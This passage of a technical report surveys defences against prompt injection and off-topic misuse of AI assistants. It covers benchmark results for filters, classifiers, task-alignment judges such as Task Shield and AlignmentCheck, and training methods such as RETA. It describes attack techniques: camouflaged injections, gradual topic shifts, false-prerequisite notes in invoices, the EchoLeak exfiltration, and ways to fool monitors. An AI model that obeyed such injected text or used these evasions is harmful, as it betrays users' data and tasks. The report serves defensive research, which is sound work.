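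Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B answered an average of 12.24% of plain off-topic questions, which they should have refused, and 82.96% of rewritten ones. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 70.72%, but this appears to be a mistake, because 70.72 is the number of percentage points by which refusals fell. Across all 12 open models in the main English results, the failure rate rose from about 30% on plain questions to about 74% on rewritten ones.

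The averages hide large differences between models. These are some of the English results, with the closed models in the last six rows.

| Model | Accepts legitimate questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses rewritten off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
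| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Qwen-3 235B performs nearly perfectly until someone rewrites the questions. Mistral 24B resists rewriting much better, but it also refuses more than a quarter of legitimate questions, so part of its resistance comes from a general tendency to refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did well on all three measures, so a system-prompt rule can withstand this kind of rewriting without making the assistant much less useful. However, Lei and colleagues show a further rewording that got Claude Opus to answer a forbidden programming question, and another that worked on GPT-5. They withheld the method, and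 single examples don't establish a success rate.

The wording of the rule also mattered. Lei and colleagues cut their system prompts into eight parts and added them back one at a time. With only the first part, Mistral 24B accepted 90.6% of legitimate questions and refused 6.8% of rewritten off-topic questions. With all eight, it accepted 71.7% and refused 76.6%. For Mistral, a longer rule worked much like a higher threshold. For Llama 3.3 70B, the full text raised refusals of plain off-topic questions from 18.4% to 70.7%, but the model never refused more than 5% of the rewritten ones.

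One successful attack can also make the next more likely to succeed. In a two-turn test on a human-resources assistant, Lei and colleagues first sent each model a rewritten question that it was likely to answer, then sent the other rewritten questions. Mistral's refusal rate on rewritten questions dropped from 92.9% to 29.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 68.9% to 2.8%.

### Two remedies that add text after the question

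Lei and colleagues tried two short additions to the end of the user's message, which they call P-ground and Q-ground. P-ground is an instruction to disregard the preceding text and go back to the system prompt before deciding. Q-ground is an instruction to reduce the request to its simplest form first. Mistral 24B had matched nearly all the rewritten questions to their originals when asked to compare them, which gave some reason to expect Q-ground to work.

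In each cell below, the first figure is the share of rewritten questions refused and the second is the share of legitimate questions accepted. All the questions are in English.

| Model | No remedy | Q-ground | P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.2% / 99.6% | 37.1% / 91.4% | 85.4% / 98.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 24.0% / 84.6% | 73.3% / 88.6% | 96.8% / 86.2% |
| Phi-4 15B | 27.8% / 95.1% | 75.1% / 90.8% | 80.0% / 84.4% |
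| Mistral 24B | 76.4% / 73.1% | 89.4% / 76.3% | 99.3% / 79.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 18.2% / 73.7% | 19.5% / 92.7% | 69.3% / 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 63.4% / 99.1% | 74.5% / 98.4% | 73.4% / 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.3% / 96.7% | 70.6% / 81.9% | 93.8% / 56.6% |

P-ground adds only one instruction, yet it greatly improves results for Llama 3.3 70B. With Gemma-3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, it makes the assistant refuse a large share of legitimate requests. The effect also depends on language. In Hindi, P-ground cut Mistral's acceptance of legitimate questions from 66.6% to 18.6%.

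The reason the additions help is unclear, because both also required the model to state "yes" or "no" before answering, and some of the gain may come from forcing an explicit decision. Training was less successful in this study. After Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples of legitimate and off-topic questions, Qwen-3 4B refused only 2.9% of plain off-topic questions, down from 59.6%. Sreedhar and colleagues had much better results from training, so the method and data evidently matter.

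### What happens when the attacker gets replies

Lei and colleagues call their rewritten questions "adaptive", but in this report's terms they are context-fitted attacks. The rewriter was given the assistant's job and its stock refusal, but it did not revise questions based on whether a tested model refused them. Nobody rewrote the questions to get around P-ground or Q-ground, so the figures for the remedies describe attacks prepared for an undefended assistant. An attacker who knew about the added text might succeed more often.

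The rewriter also added an instruction not to refuse, so OffTopicEval measures the combined effect of the on-topic disguise and this instruction, not the effect of the disguise alone. All the questions were harmless. A model may refuse a dangerous request for reasons unrelated to its permitted subject, so the failure rates do not apply to dangerous requests.

Gao, Kotta and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems*, tested a commercial assistant that helps customers find satellite images and other map data. The attacker was a language model playing a user who tries to get recipes, game code or travel advice from the assistant. It could see the assistant's replies and send up to three messages per conversation. It succeeded in 77 of 100 conversations.

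Of those 77 successes, 34 came on the first message, before the attacker had seen any reply. Another 30 came on the second message and 13 on the third. Feedback can therefore account for at most 43 of the successes, and probably fewer, since a second attempt might have worked without it.

Gao and colleagues then used an automatic method to add examples of attacks to the system prompt. The attacker's success rate fell 11 points to 66%, but with 100 conversations in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. When they instead removed the explicit prohibitions from the original prompt, the success rate was about 74%, so the prohibitions apparently had very little effect. The same model, a version of xAI's Grok, served as the assistant, the attacker and the judge, and the judge's mistakes would affect all of these figures.

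Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this is a sign of weakness against more serious attacks. The assistant in Gao and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample, at least for blunt attacks. It gave out recipes and code most of the time, but in 400 conversations it never gave an attacker its access keys, system prompt or internal addresses.

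## Detectors that look for text out of place in a document

These detectors check the retrieved document for passages that do not belong in it, whereas subject filters check the user's request. Some detectors measure how predictable the text is, and others use a model trained on examples to recognise injections.

### Perplexity filters

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a text *x* of *n* tokens:

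PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

Interest in these filters grew in 2023, after Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find strings of tokens that make a model comply with harmful requests. The strings usually look like gibberish and have very high perplexity. That August, Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed using perplexity to detect them, but found that this also flagged many ordinary prompts unless the filter took prompt length into account. By October, Sicheng Zhu and colleagues had developed AutoDAN, an attack that optimised its text to be readable as well as effective so that it could pass a perplexity filter.

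A filter that scores a whole document can miss even gibberish, because perplexity is an average. If an invoice has 480 tokens with a perplexity of 20 and 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 2,000, its overall perplexity is only about 24. Scoring short windows solves this, but an invoice also contains part numbers and account codes that are hard to predict. The $50 instruction is ordinary English and would probably look less suspicious than the codes.

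### PromptLocate and contextual inconsistency

A passage can be perfectly readable and still make the text around it harder to predict. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, use this to find the injected words in a document that someone already knows to be contaminated. An investigator can then trace the author, or remove the words and use the rest. The method has three steps:

1. It splits each sentence wherever two neighbouring words have embeddings that are too dissimilar.
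2. It runs a detector on longer and longer portions of the document, starting from the beginning. The segment that first makes the detector raise an alarm probably contains part of an injected instruction. The method removes that segment and repeats the search.
3. It looks after each instruction for injected data, such as a fake review that the attacker wants the model to process. Detectors tend to miss this material because it contains no command.

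The third step uses a contextual inconsistency score. Let *B* be the suspect passage, *C* the text that follows it, and *A* the user's instruction plus the clean text before *B*. The score is

CIS = log *P*(*C* | *A*) − log *P*(*C* | *A*, *B*)

The probabilities come from GPT-2, a small model. A positive score means *C* is less likely with *B* before it than without it. A film review in the middle of an invoice would probably make the next line item less likely, but a false total might not, since invoices contain totals.

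On a benchmark of seven standard language tasks, the text PromptLocate marked as injected closely matched the true injection (0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1) for an attack that combines several common tricks. Removing the marked text reduced the attack success score from 0.50 to 0.07. Jia and colleagues also designed eight adaptive attacks, such as scattering full stops through the injection or splicing clean text into it. Splicing lowered the match the most, but only to 0.86.

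However, the injected tasks were ones such as spam detection and grammar correction, and none of the eight attacks tried to make the injection suit the user's task. PromptLocate also runs only after a separate detector has found contamination, so an attacker who evades that detector also evades PromptLocate.

### Classifiers trained on known attacks

Many developers use a small classifier trained on examples of attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three that anyone can download: two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 (86 million and 22 million parameters) and a classifier from ProtectAI. Biswas also tested a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to detect whether a text contained an injection. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then used it for every other kind of text.

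| | ProtectAI | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Prompted Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: injections sent as separate prompts | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Missed: jailbreak prompts | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Missed: scams and misinformation in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Missed: harmless-looking instructions in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
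| Wrongly flagged: harmless documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

The harmless-looking instructions told the model, for example, to translate its answer or write it in code. They had little to do with the emails and tables containing them, so a detector of out-of-place text should have found them easily.

Biswas emphasises that the detectors gave missed attacks a score close to zero, as if there were no doubt that they were safe. For the three classifiers, this is largely because the thresholds were so low. They were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack must have scored below 0.028. The average score over all attacks, caught or missed, is better evidence. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, Biswas's figures imply that this average was about 0.003 for the harmless-looking instructions.

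A further experiment shows why the classifiers miss so much. ProtectAI's classifier gave harmless-looking instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. To rule out length as the cause, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of coherent text or meaningless padding. The score was 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in padding. A detector that compared a passage with its surroundings should do the reverse and score the instruction higher when it appears in an unrelated document. Prompt-Guard-2 gave these instructions almost no weight in any setting, apparently because it reacts to harmful wording.

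The prompted Qwen model missed most of the harmless-looking instructions because its threshold, chosen on separate prompts, was too high for documents. A developer could correct this, since the model would score a contaminated document above a harmless one about 91% of the time, even with these instructions. ProtectAI's classifier would do so about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so no threshold would help much.

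But a prompted detector can follow instructions in the text it checks. When Biswas added a line telling the detector that the content was safe, Qwen's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9% on a separate set of attacks. The same line helped the larger Prompt-Guard-2 recognise the attacks, and its miss rate fell from 55.7% to 4.3%. Biswas also had a language model rewrite injections as innocuous prose, which raised the classifiers' miss rate to nearly 100%.

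### Domain-camouflaged injection

In May 2026, Pai published the main test of prompted detectors against the document-matched injections described earlier, which Pai calls "domain-camouflaged". The test has 45 tasks, 15 each in finance, law and general question answering. Each task has a document of 200 to 400 words and a wrong answer the attacker wants, such as a recommendation to sell a share. The detector is a language model prompted with three examples of static injections and two clean documents. It then labels a new document and outputs a confidence level.

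Llama 3.1 8B detected 93.8% of static injections but 9.7% of camouflaged ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 100% of static injections and 55.6% of camouflaged ones. Pai calls this difference the camouflage detection gap. It was large in all three fields and, for both models, largest in law, where formal clauses may hide the injected text well. According to Pai, the detectors had learned to look for commands and claims of authority, but the camouflaged text presented the attacker's answer as an expert's conclusion.

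The detectors' reported confidence did not help identify the attacks they missed. Llama reported high confidence in its verdict on 118 of the 122 camouflaged attacks it missed, and Gemini did so on 58 of 60. Llama also reported high confidence on every camouflaged attack it caught, so a developer could not use its confidence to choose which cases a person should review.

Pai then added one camouflaged example per field to the detector's prompt. Gemini's detection rate rose from 54.8% to 90.4%, but Llama's rose only from 11.1% to 19.4%. Pai suggests that the stronger model could infer a general pattern from three examples. Pai reports no false-positive rate, so Gemini may also have started flagging honest expert opinions.

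The study is by one author and used two models that were already old in 2026. Its figures are also inconsistent. On Llama, it reports 122 missed attacks and 14 caught ones, a total of 136, but there were 135 trials. It also gives the detection rate before the extra examples as 9.7%, 10.4% and 11.1% in different places. These discrepancies are small compared with a fall of 84 percentage points. More importantly, the attacks were not adaptive, and an attacker who revised the text after each detection might have got more of it past Gemini.

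Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, detected none of the camouflaged injections, but this result deserves less weight because the classifier screens for categories such as violence and hate speech, and it caught only 11.1% of the static injections. Pai (2026) adds in *PARSE* that this test used substitutes for the camouflaged texts because the originals had not been kept.

### Evading the detector and fooling the assistant

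An injection that gets past the detector still has to influence the assistant. As reported earlier, camouflage lowered the attack success rate on Llama and raised it on Gemini, but those rates were measured without a detector blocking documents. Multiplying the share of attacks the detector missed by the share that worked gives an estimate of the success rate if flagged documents were blocked.

| Assistant and attack | Missed by the detector | Worked without the detector | Estimated to do both |
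|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, static | 6.2% | 18.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama, camouflaged | 90.3% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| Gemini, static | 0% | 55.4% | 0% |
| Gemini, camouflaged | 44.4% | 65.9% | 29.3% |

By this estimate, camouflage helps the attacker overall on both models, even though it makes Llama less likely to follow the injection. The calculation assumes that the attacks a detector misses are as likely to work as the ones it catches. This was roughly true when Biswas tested injections on Qwen2.5-7B. For the two larger classifiers, between 38% and 44% of the missed injections worked, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught ones. But Biswas used different attacks and detectors, and wording that hides an injection well could also make it less likely to work.

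### Changing how the assistant reads the document

Developers can also try to make an undetected injection less effective. Pai's follow-up of June 2026, *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, compared three ways of doing this:

- Spotlighting puts markers around retrieved text to tell the model that it is untrusted.
- Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the retrieved text.
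- Paraphrasing has a language model rewrite the retrieved text in neutral language before the assistant reads it.

The study used the same 45 tasks. The table shows how often camouflaged injections succeeded, with 90 trials for each figure.

| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
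| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every static attack even without a defence, so a test with static attacks alone would have made it look immune. Paraphrasing reduced the success of camouflaged attacks by 55% to 84%, depending on the model, and the assistants completed more of their users' tasks. In one case, an injected comment played down the risk of an investment fund, but after paraphrasing, the assistant reported the level of risk stated in the rest of the document.

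Nobody optimised an attack against the paraphraser. An attacker could run a similar model and keep only the injections whose meaning survives paraphrasing. Pai leaves open whether this would work on financial documents, where paraphrasing was less effective on two of the three models. The $50 instruction raises the same difficulty, because a faithful paraphrase of an invoice has to keep the total, and the paraphraser may be unable to identify which total is genuine.

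Without a defence, attacks on Gemini succeeded 65.9% of the time in May but 21.1% in June on the same tasks, which is also puzzling. The attack texts or the way of judging success must have made a large difference, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

The benefit of paraphrasing disappeared in Pai's PARSE study, which used 122 excerpts of up to 500 words from real documents, including company filings, US federal regulations and medical abstracts. Without a defence, 25.4% of camouflaged injections succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. Paraphrasing reduced this to 24.6%, a difference of one attack, and lowered utility from 91.8% to 82.8%. One paraphrase replaced a company's sales figures with a remark about substantial growth, so an assistant could no longer answer questions about the amounts. Spotlighting and sandwiching each reduced the attack success rate to 18.9%.

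Pai concludes that results from invented documents do not carry over to real ones. That may be right, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new tasks and injections for this study, and using a different model could also explain part of the change.

Pai's proposed defence, also called PARSE, scores each sentence for signs of injection, lists the document's facts, rewrites the suspicious sentences, and checks that the facts are still there. Attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time, the lowest rate in the study, and utility was 86.9%. The improvement over no defence was not statistically significant after Pai allowed for the number of defences compared. Injected sentences had an average suspicion score of 0.41, compared with 0.02 for legitimate ones, but fewer than half of the injected sentences scored high enough to trigger a thorough rewrite.

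Pai did not test PARSE against an attacker who knew how it worked, but described two likely weaknesses. To save money, the system gives documents that contain few directives a simple paraphrase, and 59% of the documents received one. An attacker could write an injection with few enough directives to get the same treatment. The system also tries to preserve everything it has listed as a fact. If it lists a false total of $50, the rewriting step has to keep it.

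### A gradual change of subject

Pai's injections stay within the document's field, but an attacker who wants something unrelated can lead up to it gradually. *TopicAttack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) inserts an invented conversation between a user and an assistant into the document, starting with a question about the document's subject and moving towards the attacker's subject over five exchanges. In their example, a page about the city of Jacksonville leads to a request for a coffee advertisement. A reminder at the end to ignore any later instructions is meant to counter sandwiching.

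The attacker knows the document but not the user's request or the defence, so the attack is context-fitted rather than adaptive. The table shows its success rate on 900 questions with injected documents, alongside that of the best of five older attacks.

| Model and defence | Best older attack | TopicAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sandwiching | 9.8% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o, spotlighting | 28.3% | 99.6% |
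| GPT-4.1, sandwiching | 16.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4.1, spotlighting | 26.8% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign | 4.2% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 0.2% | 0.4% |

SecAlign trains a model to follow the user's instruction rather than one found in the data. It failed on Llama 3.1 but not on Llama 3, so results from a single model are not enough to judge the method.

Chen and colleagues found that the gradual approach lowered the perplexity of the injected instruction, measured in the context of the whole prompt. They think this helps explain the attack's success. The reminder also matters. Without it, the attack's success rate against sandwiching on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72.7% to 46.8% on a second set of questions.

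None of these defences includes an injection detector, so the results do not show that TopicAttack would get past one. The subject changes smoothly, but a conversation with labelled speakers is unusual in an encyclopaedia article, so a detector could look for that format.

### Commands and statements

An attacker can avoid giving a command. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that had access to a user's files, email and the web. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a web page with a false compliance alert while helping with a software incident. The alert had three versions with the same visual design.

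Two versions told the agent to update a record. With one, the agent checked four other sources, found nothing to support the alert, and left the record alone. With the other, it identified a prompt injection but quoted the attacker's false value in its warning, which Wei and colleagues counted as a partial failure. The third version only stated that a recorded value did not match the live system. The agent accepted this and reported the false value to a vice-president as a serious problem.

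Wei and colleagues conclude that commands trigger the model's defences but statements do not. Three cases on one model are weak evidence for such a general rule. The attacker's goal also changed with the wording, since the commands were meant to get a record changed, while the statement only had to appear in a report. Still, reporting discrepancies was part of the agent's job, and a detector that looks for commands would have found none in the third alert.

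In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a related weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Aim's researchers sent an email whose instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system. Microsoft's injection classifier did not block it. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the attacker through a web address, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

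## Judges that ask whether an instruction serves the user's task

To get past a task-alignment judge, an injected task must seem to help the user; polite wording and the right vocabulary are not enough. The email in the EchoLeak attack read like ordinary correspondence, but sending company information to a stranger does nothing to answer a user's question. However, the judge is usually a language model too, so an attacker can try to mislead it as well as the assistant.

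### Task Shield

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, proposed that defences should check whether an instruction serves the user, rather than whether it is harmful. (This is Feiran Jia, not the Jia of PromptLocate.) In one example, a user wants the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu, but the menu's footer includes a line telling assistants to add instructions and costs for every other dish. Obeying that line would do little damage, but the user did not ask for the extra information and would pay for the longer answer. Under their definition, an instruction is aligned only if it helps achieve at least one thing the user asked for.

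Task Shield uses a language model to apply this definition to every message, in three steps:

1. It extracts instructions. From the user's message it makes a list of goals, rewriting questions as instructions. From the assistant's messages and the tool results it takes anything that someone could act on, even if the instruction is inside another one.
2. It scores each extracted instruction *e* against each user goal *t*. The score *s*(*e*, *t*) runs from 0 for no contribution to 1 for a direct contribution, and the total is *S*(*e*) = Σ *s*(*e*, *t*). Task Shield flags the instruction only if *S*(*e*) = 0.
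3. It sends feedback to the assistant, naming the flagged instruction, warning of the risk and repeating the user's goals.

If the flagged instruction came from a tool result, the assistant still receives the result with the warning attached. If the assistant proposes a misaligned tool call, Task Shield blocks the call and prompts the assistant to reconsider.

Jia and colleagues first had the model answer only "aligned" or "not aligned", but it sometimes rejected legitimate preparation. For example, an assistant has to check which meeting rooms are free before booking one, but the check does not itself book a room. The graded score solved this problem but also made attacks easier, because an injected task that scores 0.1 passes just as easily as one that scores 1.

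The table shows the results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with the benchmark's standard attack message.

| Setting | ASR, no defence | ASR, Task Shield | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 11.4% | 1.4% | 64.3% | 72.9% |
| Workspace | 40.4% | 0.4% | 24.2% | 62.5% |
| Bank | 62.5% | 6.3% | 69.4% | 82.6% |
| Slack | 92.4% | 1.0% | 63.8% | 64.8% |
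| All | 47.7% | 2.1% | 50.1% | 69.8% |

Task Shield raised utility on clean inputs from 69.1% to 73.2%. The remaining attack success rate was highest on the banking tasks. Users and attackers there often both want a payment made, which may make judging harder, but Jia and colleagues did not investigate the reason.

In the Slack setting with GPT-4o-mini, Task Shield increased the time for a typical conversation from 6 seconds to 63. Checking only the tool results reduced this to 19 seconds. That version let through 4.8% of attacks, compared with 1.0% for the full system, but the assistant completed more of its users' tasks under attack (63.8% compared with 50.5%).

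Jia and colleagues tested three fixed attacks, ran one trial per task and used only OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that an attacker who probes the judge might make the extraction or the scoring fail. They also note that an attacker could run the same alignment check to see whether an instruction would pass. Since the paper prints the judge's prompts, the attacker could do this privately with a similar model, without leaving failed attempts in anyone's logs.

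*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) studies assistants that operate a computer through screenshots. It includes Task Shield for comparison, but tests only the half that checks the assistant's output.

### AlignmentCheck

Some judges examine the assistant's reasoning. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source guards that Meta uses in its own products. One of them, AlignmentCheck, is a language model that receives a few worked examples and then checks the assistant's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for contradictions and signs that the assistant has turned away from the user's goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck experimental.

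AlignmentCheck is a second defence after PromptGuard 2, the small classifier that Biswas tested. In Meta's example, a user asks for a cheap beach holiday, and a travel site contains a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. PromptGuard 2 scans the page and may remove it. If it misses the instruction, AlignmentCheck should detect when the assistant starts to summarise the chat history, and stop the assistant before it sends anything.

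According to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a guide for developers, PromptGuard 2 alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 7.5%, and adding AlignmentCheck reduced it to 1.75%. This rate is not directly comparable with Task Shield's 2.1%, because the undefended assistant in Meta's test was much harder to attack than the one in Jia and colleagues' test.

Sending someone's chat history to a stranger is an obvious departure from planning a holiday. With the $50 instruction, however, the assistant might reason only about the invoice. It would read the document, find a total and put it in the summary, so an auditor that looks for a change of goal might find nothing wrong.

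The attacker can also influence the reasoning that AlignmentCheck reads, because the assistant writes that reasoning after reading the attacker's text. *Agent-as-a-Proxy* (2026) attacks AlignmentCheck and other monitors of this kind.

### PromptSleuth

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) compares tasks using short labels. A language model summarises each task in the system prompt and each task in the incoming text in two to five words, such as "manage email" or "send API token". It then marks each pair as related or unrelated. If an incoming task is unrelated to all the permitted ones, PromptSleuth flags the whole input.

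The labels leave out wording, so paraphrasing an injection or hiding it in a data format should make little difference. On AgentDojo, PromptSleuth missed 5.3% of attacks with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 3.4% with GPT-5-mini. It wrongly flagged 2.9% and 2.4% of harmless inputs, respectively.

Wang and colleagues also built a larger benchmark with newer tricks, such as emotional appeals, and with inputs that mix several tasks. As the judge, GPT-4.1-mini missed only 0.1% of these attacks but wrongly flagged 14.5% of the harmless inputs, because it misclassified task-like passages in the data as real tasks. GPT-5-mini lowered the false alarm rate to 0.1%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning did not reliably help, and in a smaller test it raised GPT-4.1-mini's miss rate from 0% to 14.9%.

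The short labels also leave out details that matter. Wang and colleagues admit that PromptSleuth treats booking the cheapest hotel and booking the most expensive one as almost identical. Likewise, the invoice instructions "report the total" and "report a total of $50" could both become "report invoice total".

The method may have a second gap, depending on which version a developer uses. The prompt in the paper compares incoming tasks only with permitted ones, but the pseudocode compares every task with every other task and flags one only if it is unrelated to all of them. Two injected tasks that are related to each other would therefore both pass under the pseudocode.

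Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send unlimited prompts and learn from the replies, but their benchmarks contain fixed texts. Low attack success rates on such texts are not hard to get. The simple filtering that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used on AgentDojo also had a rate of zero, or the lowest of the defences compared, on three other benchmarks.

### False prerequisites and open requests

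An attacker can get an injected task past a task-alignment judge by presenting it as something the assistant must do before it can finish the user's task. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice. A bare instruction to report the total as $50 should score zero, because a false total makes the summary worse. The attacker can instead add a note to the invoice saying that the supplier has corrected the total to $50 and that readers must apply the correction before using any of the figures.

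If the claim were true, an accurate summary would require applying the correction. A judge that accepts the claim will therefore give the instruction a positive score, and Task Shield lets through anything that scores above zero. Its prompts tell the judge to be careful with instructions from tools and to give zero to steps it cannot justify, but also to fill in missing details from the conversation so far. When the judge checks the assistant's next action, that conversation already includes the invoice, so the attacker can supply the justification as well as the instruction.

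Other requests are so open that the injected task does fall within them. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the assistant to complete the tasks on a to-do list, which are to pay the electricity bill and buy groceries. If an attacker adds an item to the list, completing it also serves the request as worded. The same thing happens if the user says "do whatever this invoice asks" and the invoice contains an instruction to log a $50 payment. A judge that asks whether the instruction serves the user's request would be correct to answer yes, so the attacker does not need it to accept a false claim.

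These made-up cases show the difference:

| User's request | What the attacker adds to the invoice | Does it serve the request? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the invoice | An order to report $50 | No | A competent judge |
| Summarise the invoice | A false claim that a correction to $50 must come first | Only if the claim is true | A record kept outside the invoice |
| Do whatever the invoice asks | A request to log the payment as $50 | Yes, as worded | A narrower request, or asking the user to confirm |

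A more capable judge might find the correction suspicious, and a judge that could look up the original order could show that the correction was false. Neither could work out how much authority the user meant to give the invoice, so a better model would fix at most one of the two failures.

An invoice that simply states a false total contains no instruction for Task Shield to extract, and reporting that total looks like part of an ordinary summary.

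Testers can overlook such an attack if they check only whether the assistant produced a summary. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task, scores the attack and the user's task separately. When the result is free text, such as an email, a language model answers a yes-or-no question about that text alone. The model answers three times, and the benchmark uses the majority answer.

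### How RETA trains an assistant to check its own actions

In June 2026, He and colleagues published RETA (short for "reasoning-enabled task alignment"), which trains the assistant to judge its own next action. They argue that most defences, including filters, warning markers and models trained to ignore commands in data, make the mistake of reacting to features of the text that the assistant has read. The attacker controls that text and can change those features without changing the goal. Against a filter trained on commands, for example, He and colleagues' search program found a version of the injection that contained no command and instead described the attacker's goal as something a meeting had agreed was necessary. RETA compares the assistant's actions with the user's request, which the attacker cannot change.

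He and colleagues include Task Shield in this criticism. They say it puts the user's task in the system prompt and relies on the assistant to follow it, without checking the next action. That conflicts with Jia and colleagues' own account, in which the judge scores each proposed tool call and blocks any that scores zero. He and colleagues did not run Task Shield, so their experiments cannot show which of the two systems is better.

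They also criticise training a model on attacks that another model has invented, because the attacking model tends to find one trick that works and repeat it. When He and colleagues tried this with RL-Hammer, which rewards the attacking model for each success, the attacks clustered around two templates. After training on them, Qwen3-4B became more vulnerable to a family of attacks it had not seen, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

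RETA's attacking model therefore earns a reward for variety as well as for success. It attacks an undefended copy of the assistant, and the program measures variety as follows:

1. A language model writes a short description of the strategy behind each injection, such as pretending that the current task has finished. This prevents a mere paraphrase from counting as a new strategy.
2. The program breaks the descriptions of earlier successful strategies down into 32 recurring elements, and looks for a small combination of them that matches the new description.
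3. Another model rates how fully those elements explain the new injection, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (completely).

If the rating is *r*, the reward for variety is

1 − (*r* − 1)/4

A familiar strategy with a rating of 5 gets a reward of 0, while an unusual one with a rating of 2 gets 0.75. Every 50 training steps, the program works out the elements again and includes successful strategies that had a rating of 1 or 2, so the reward for a new strategy soon becomes small.

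The evidence for the variety reward is encouraging but thin. He and colleagues trained defenders on attacks from successive phases of the search and tested each one against a type of attack they had kept out of training. This attack's success rate fell from 50.0% to 20.0% with the reward and rose from 20.0% to 25.0% without it. Both changes are in the direction they hoped for, but the two runs started 30 points apart and finished only five points apart.

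In the second stage, the assistant trains on the successful attacks. It writes out its reasoning before each action, and a judge model checks that the reasoning identifies any text that tries to divert the assistant and that the planned tool calls follow from the user's task alone. The assistant also earns rewards for completing the user's task and for not completing the injected one. These two rewards carry more weight than the reward for reasoning, because a model could otherwise score well by describing an attack while carrying it out.

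The written reasoning seems to help. In a preliminary test on Qwen3-4B, a search-based adaptive attack succeeded 40.0% of the time after ordinary training on attacks. Adding task-alignment reasoning to the training examples reduced this to 27.5%, and the complete method reduced it to 7.5%. PromptSleuth's judge got no such benefit from reasoning, perhaps because it was not trained to use it.

### RETA under adaptive attack

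He and colleagues trained RETA on simulated shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, then tested it on AgentDojo's four original settings with six adaptive attacks. The table gives each attack's number of successes in 40 cases. MetaSecAlign, a successor to the SecAlign training method, was the strongest of the older defences they compared.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B, no defence | Qwen3-4B, MetaSecAlign | Qwen3-4B, RETA | Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | Llama 3.1 8B, MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.1 8B, RETA |
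|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy | 13 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Genetic Search | 23 | 10 | 3 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| AutoInject | 14 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| RL-Hammer | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
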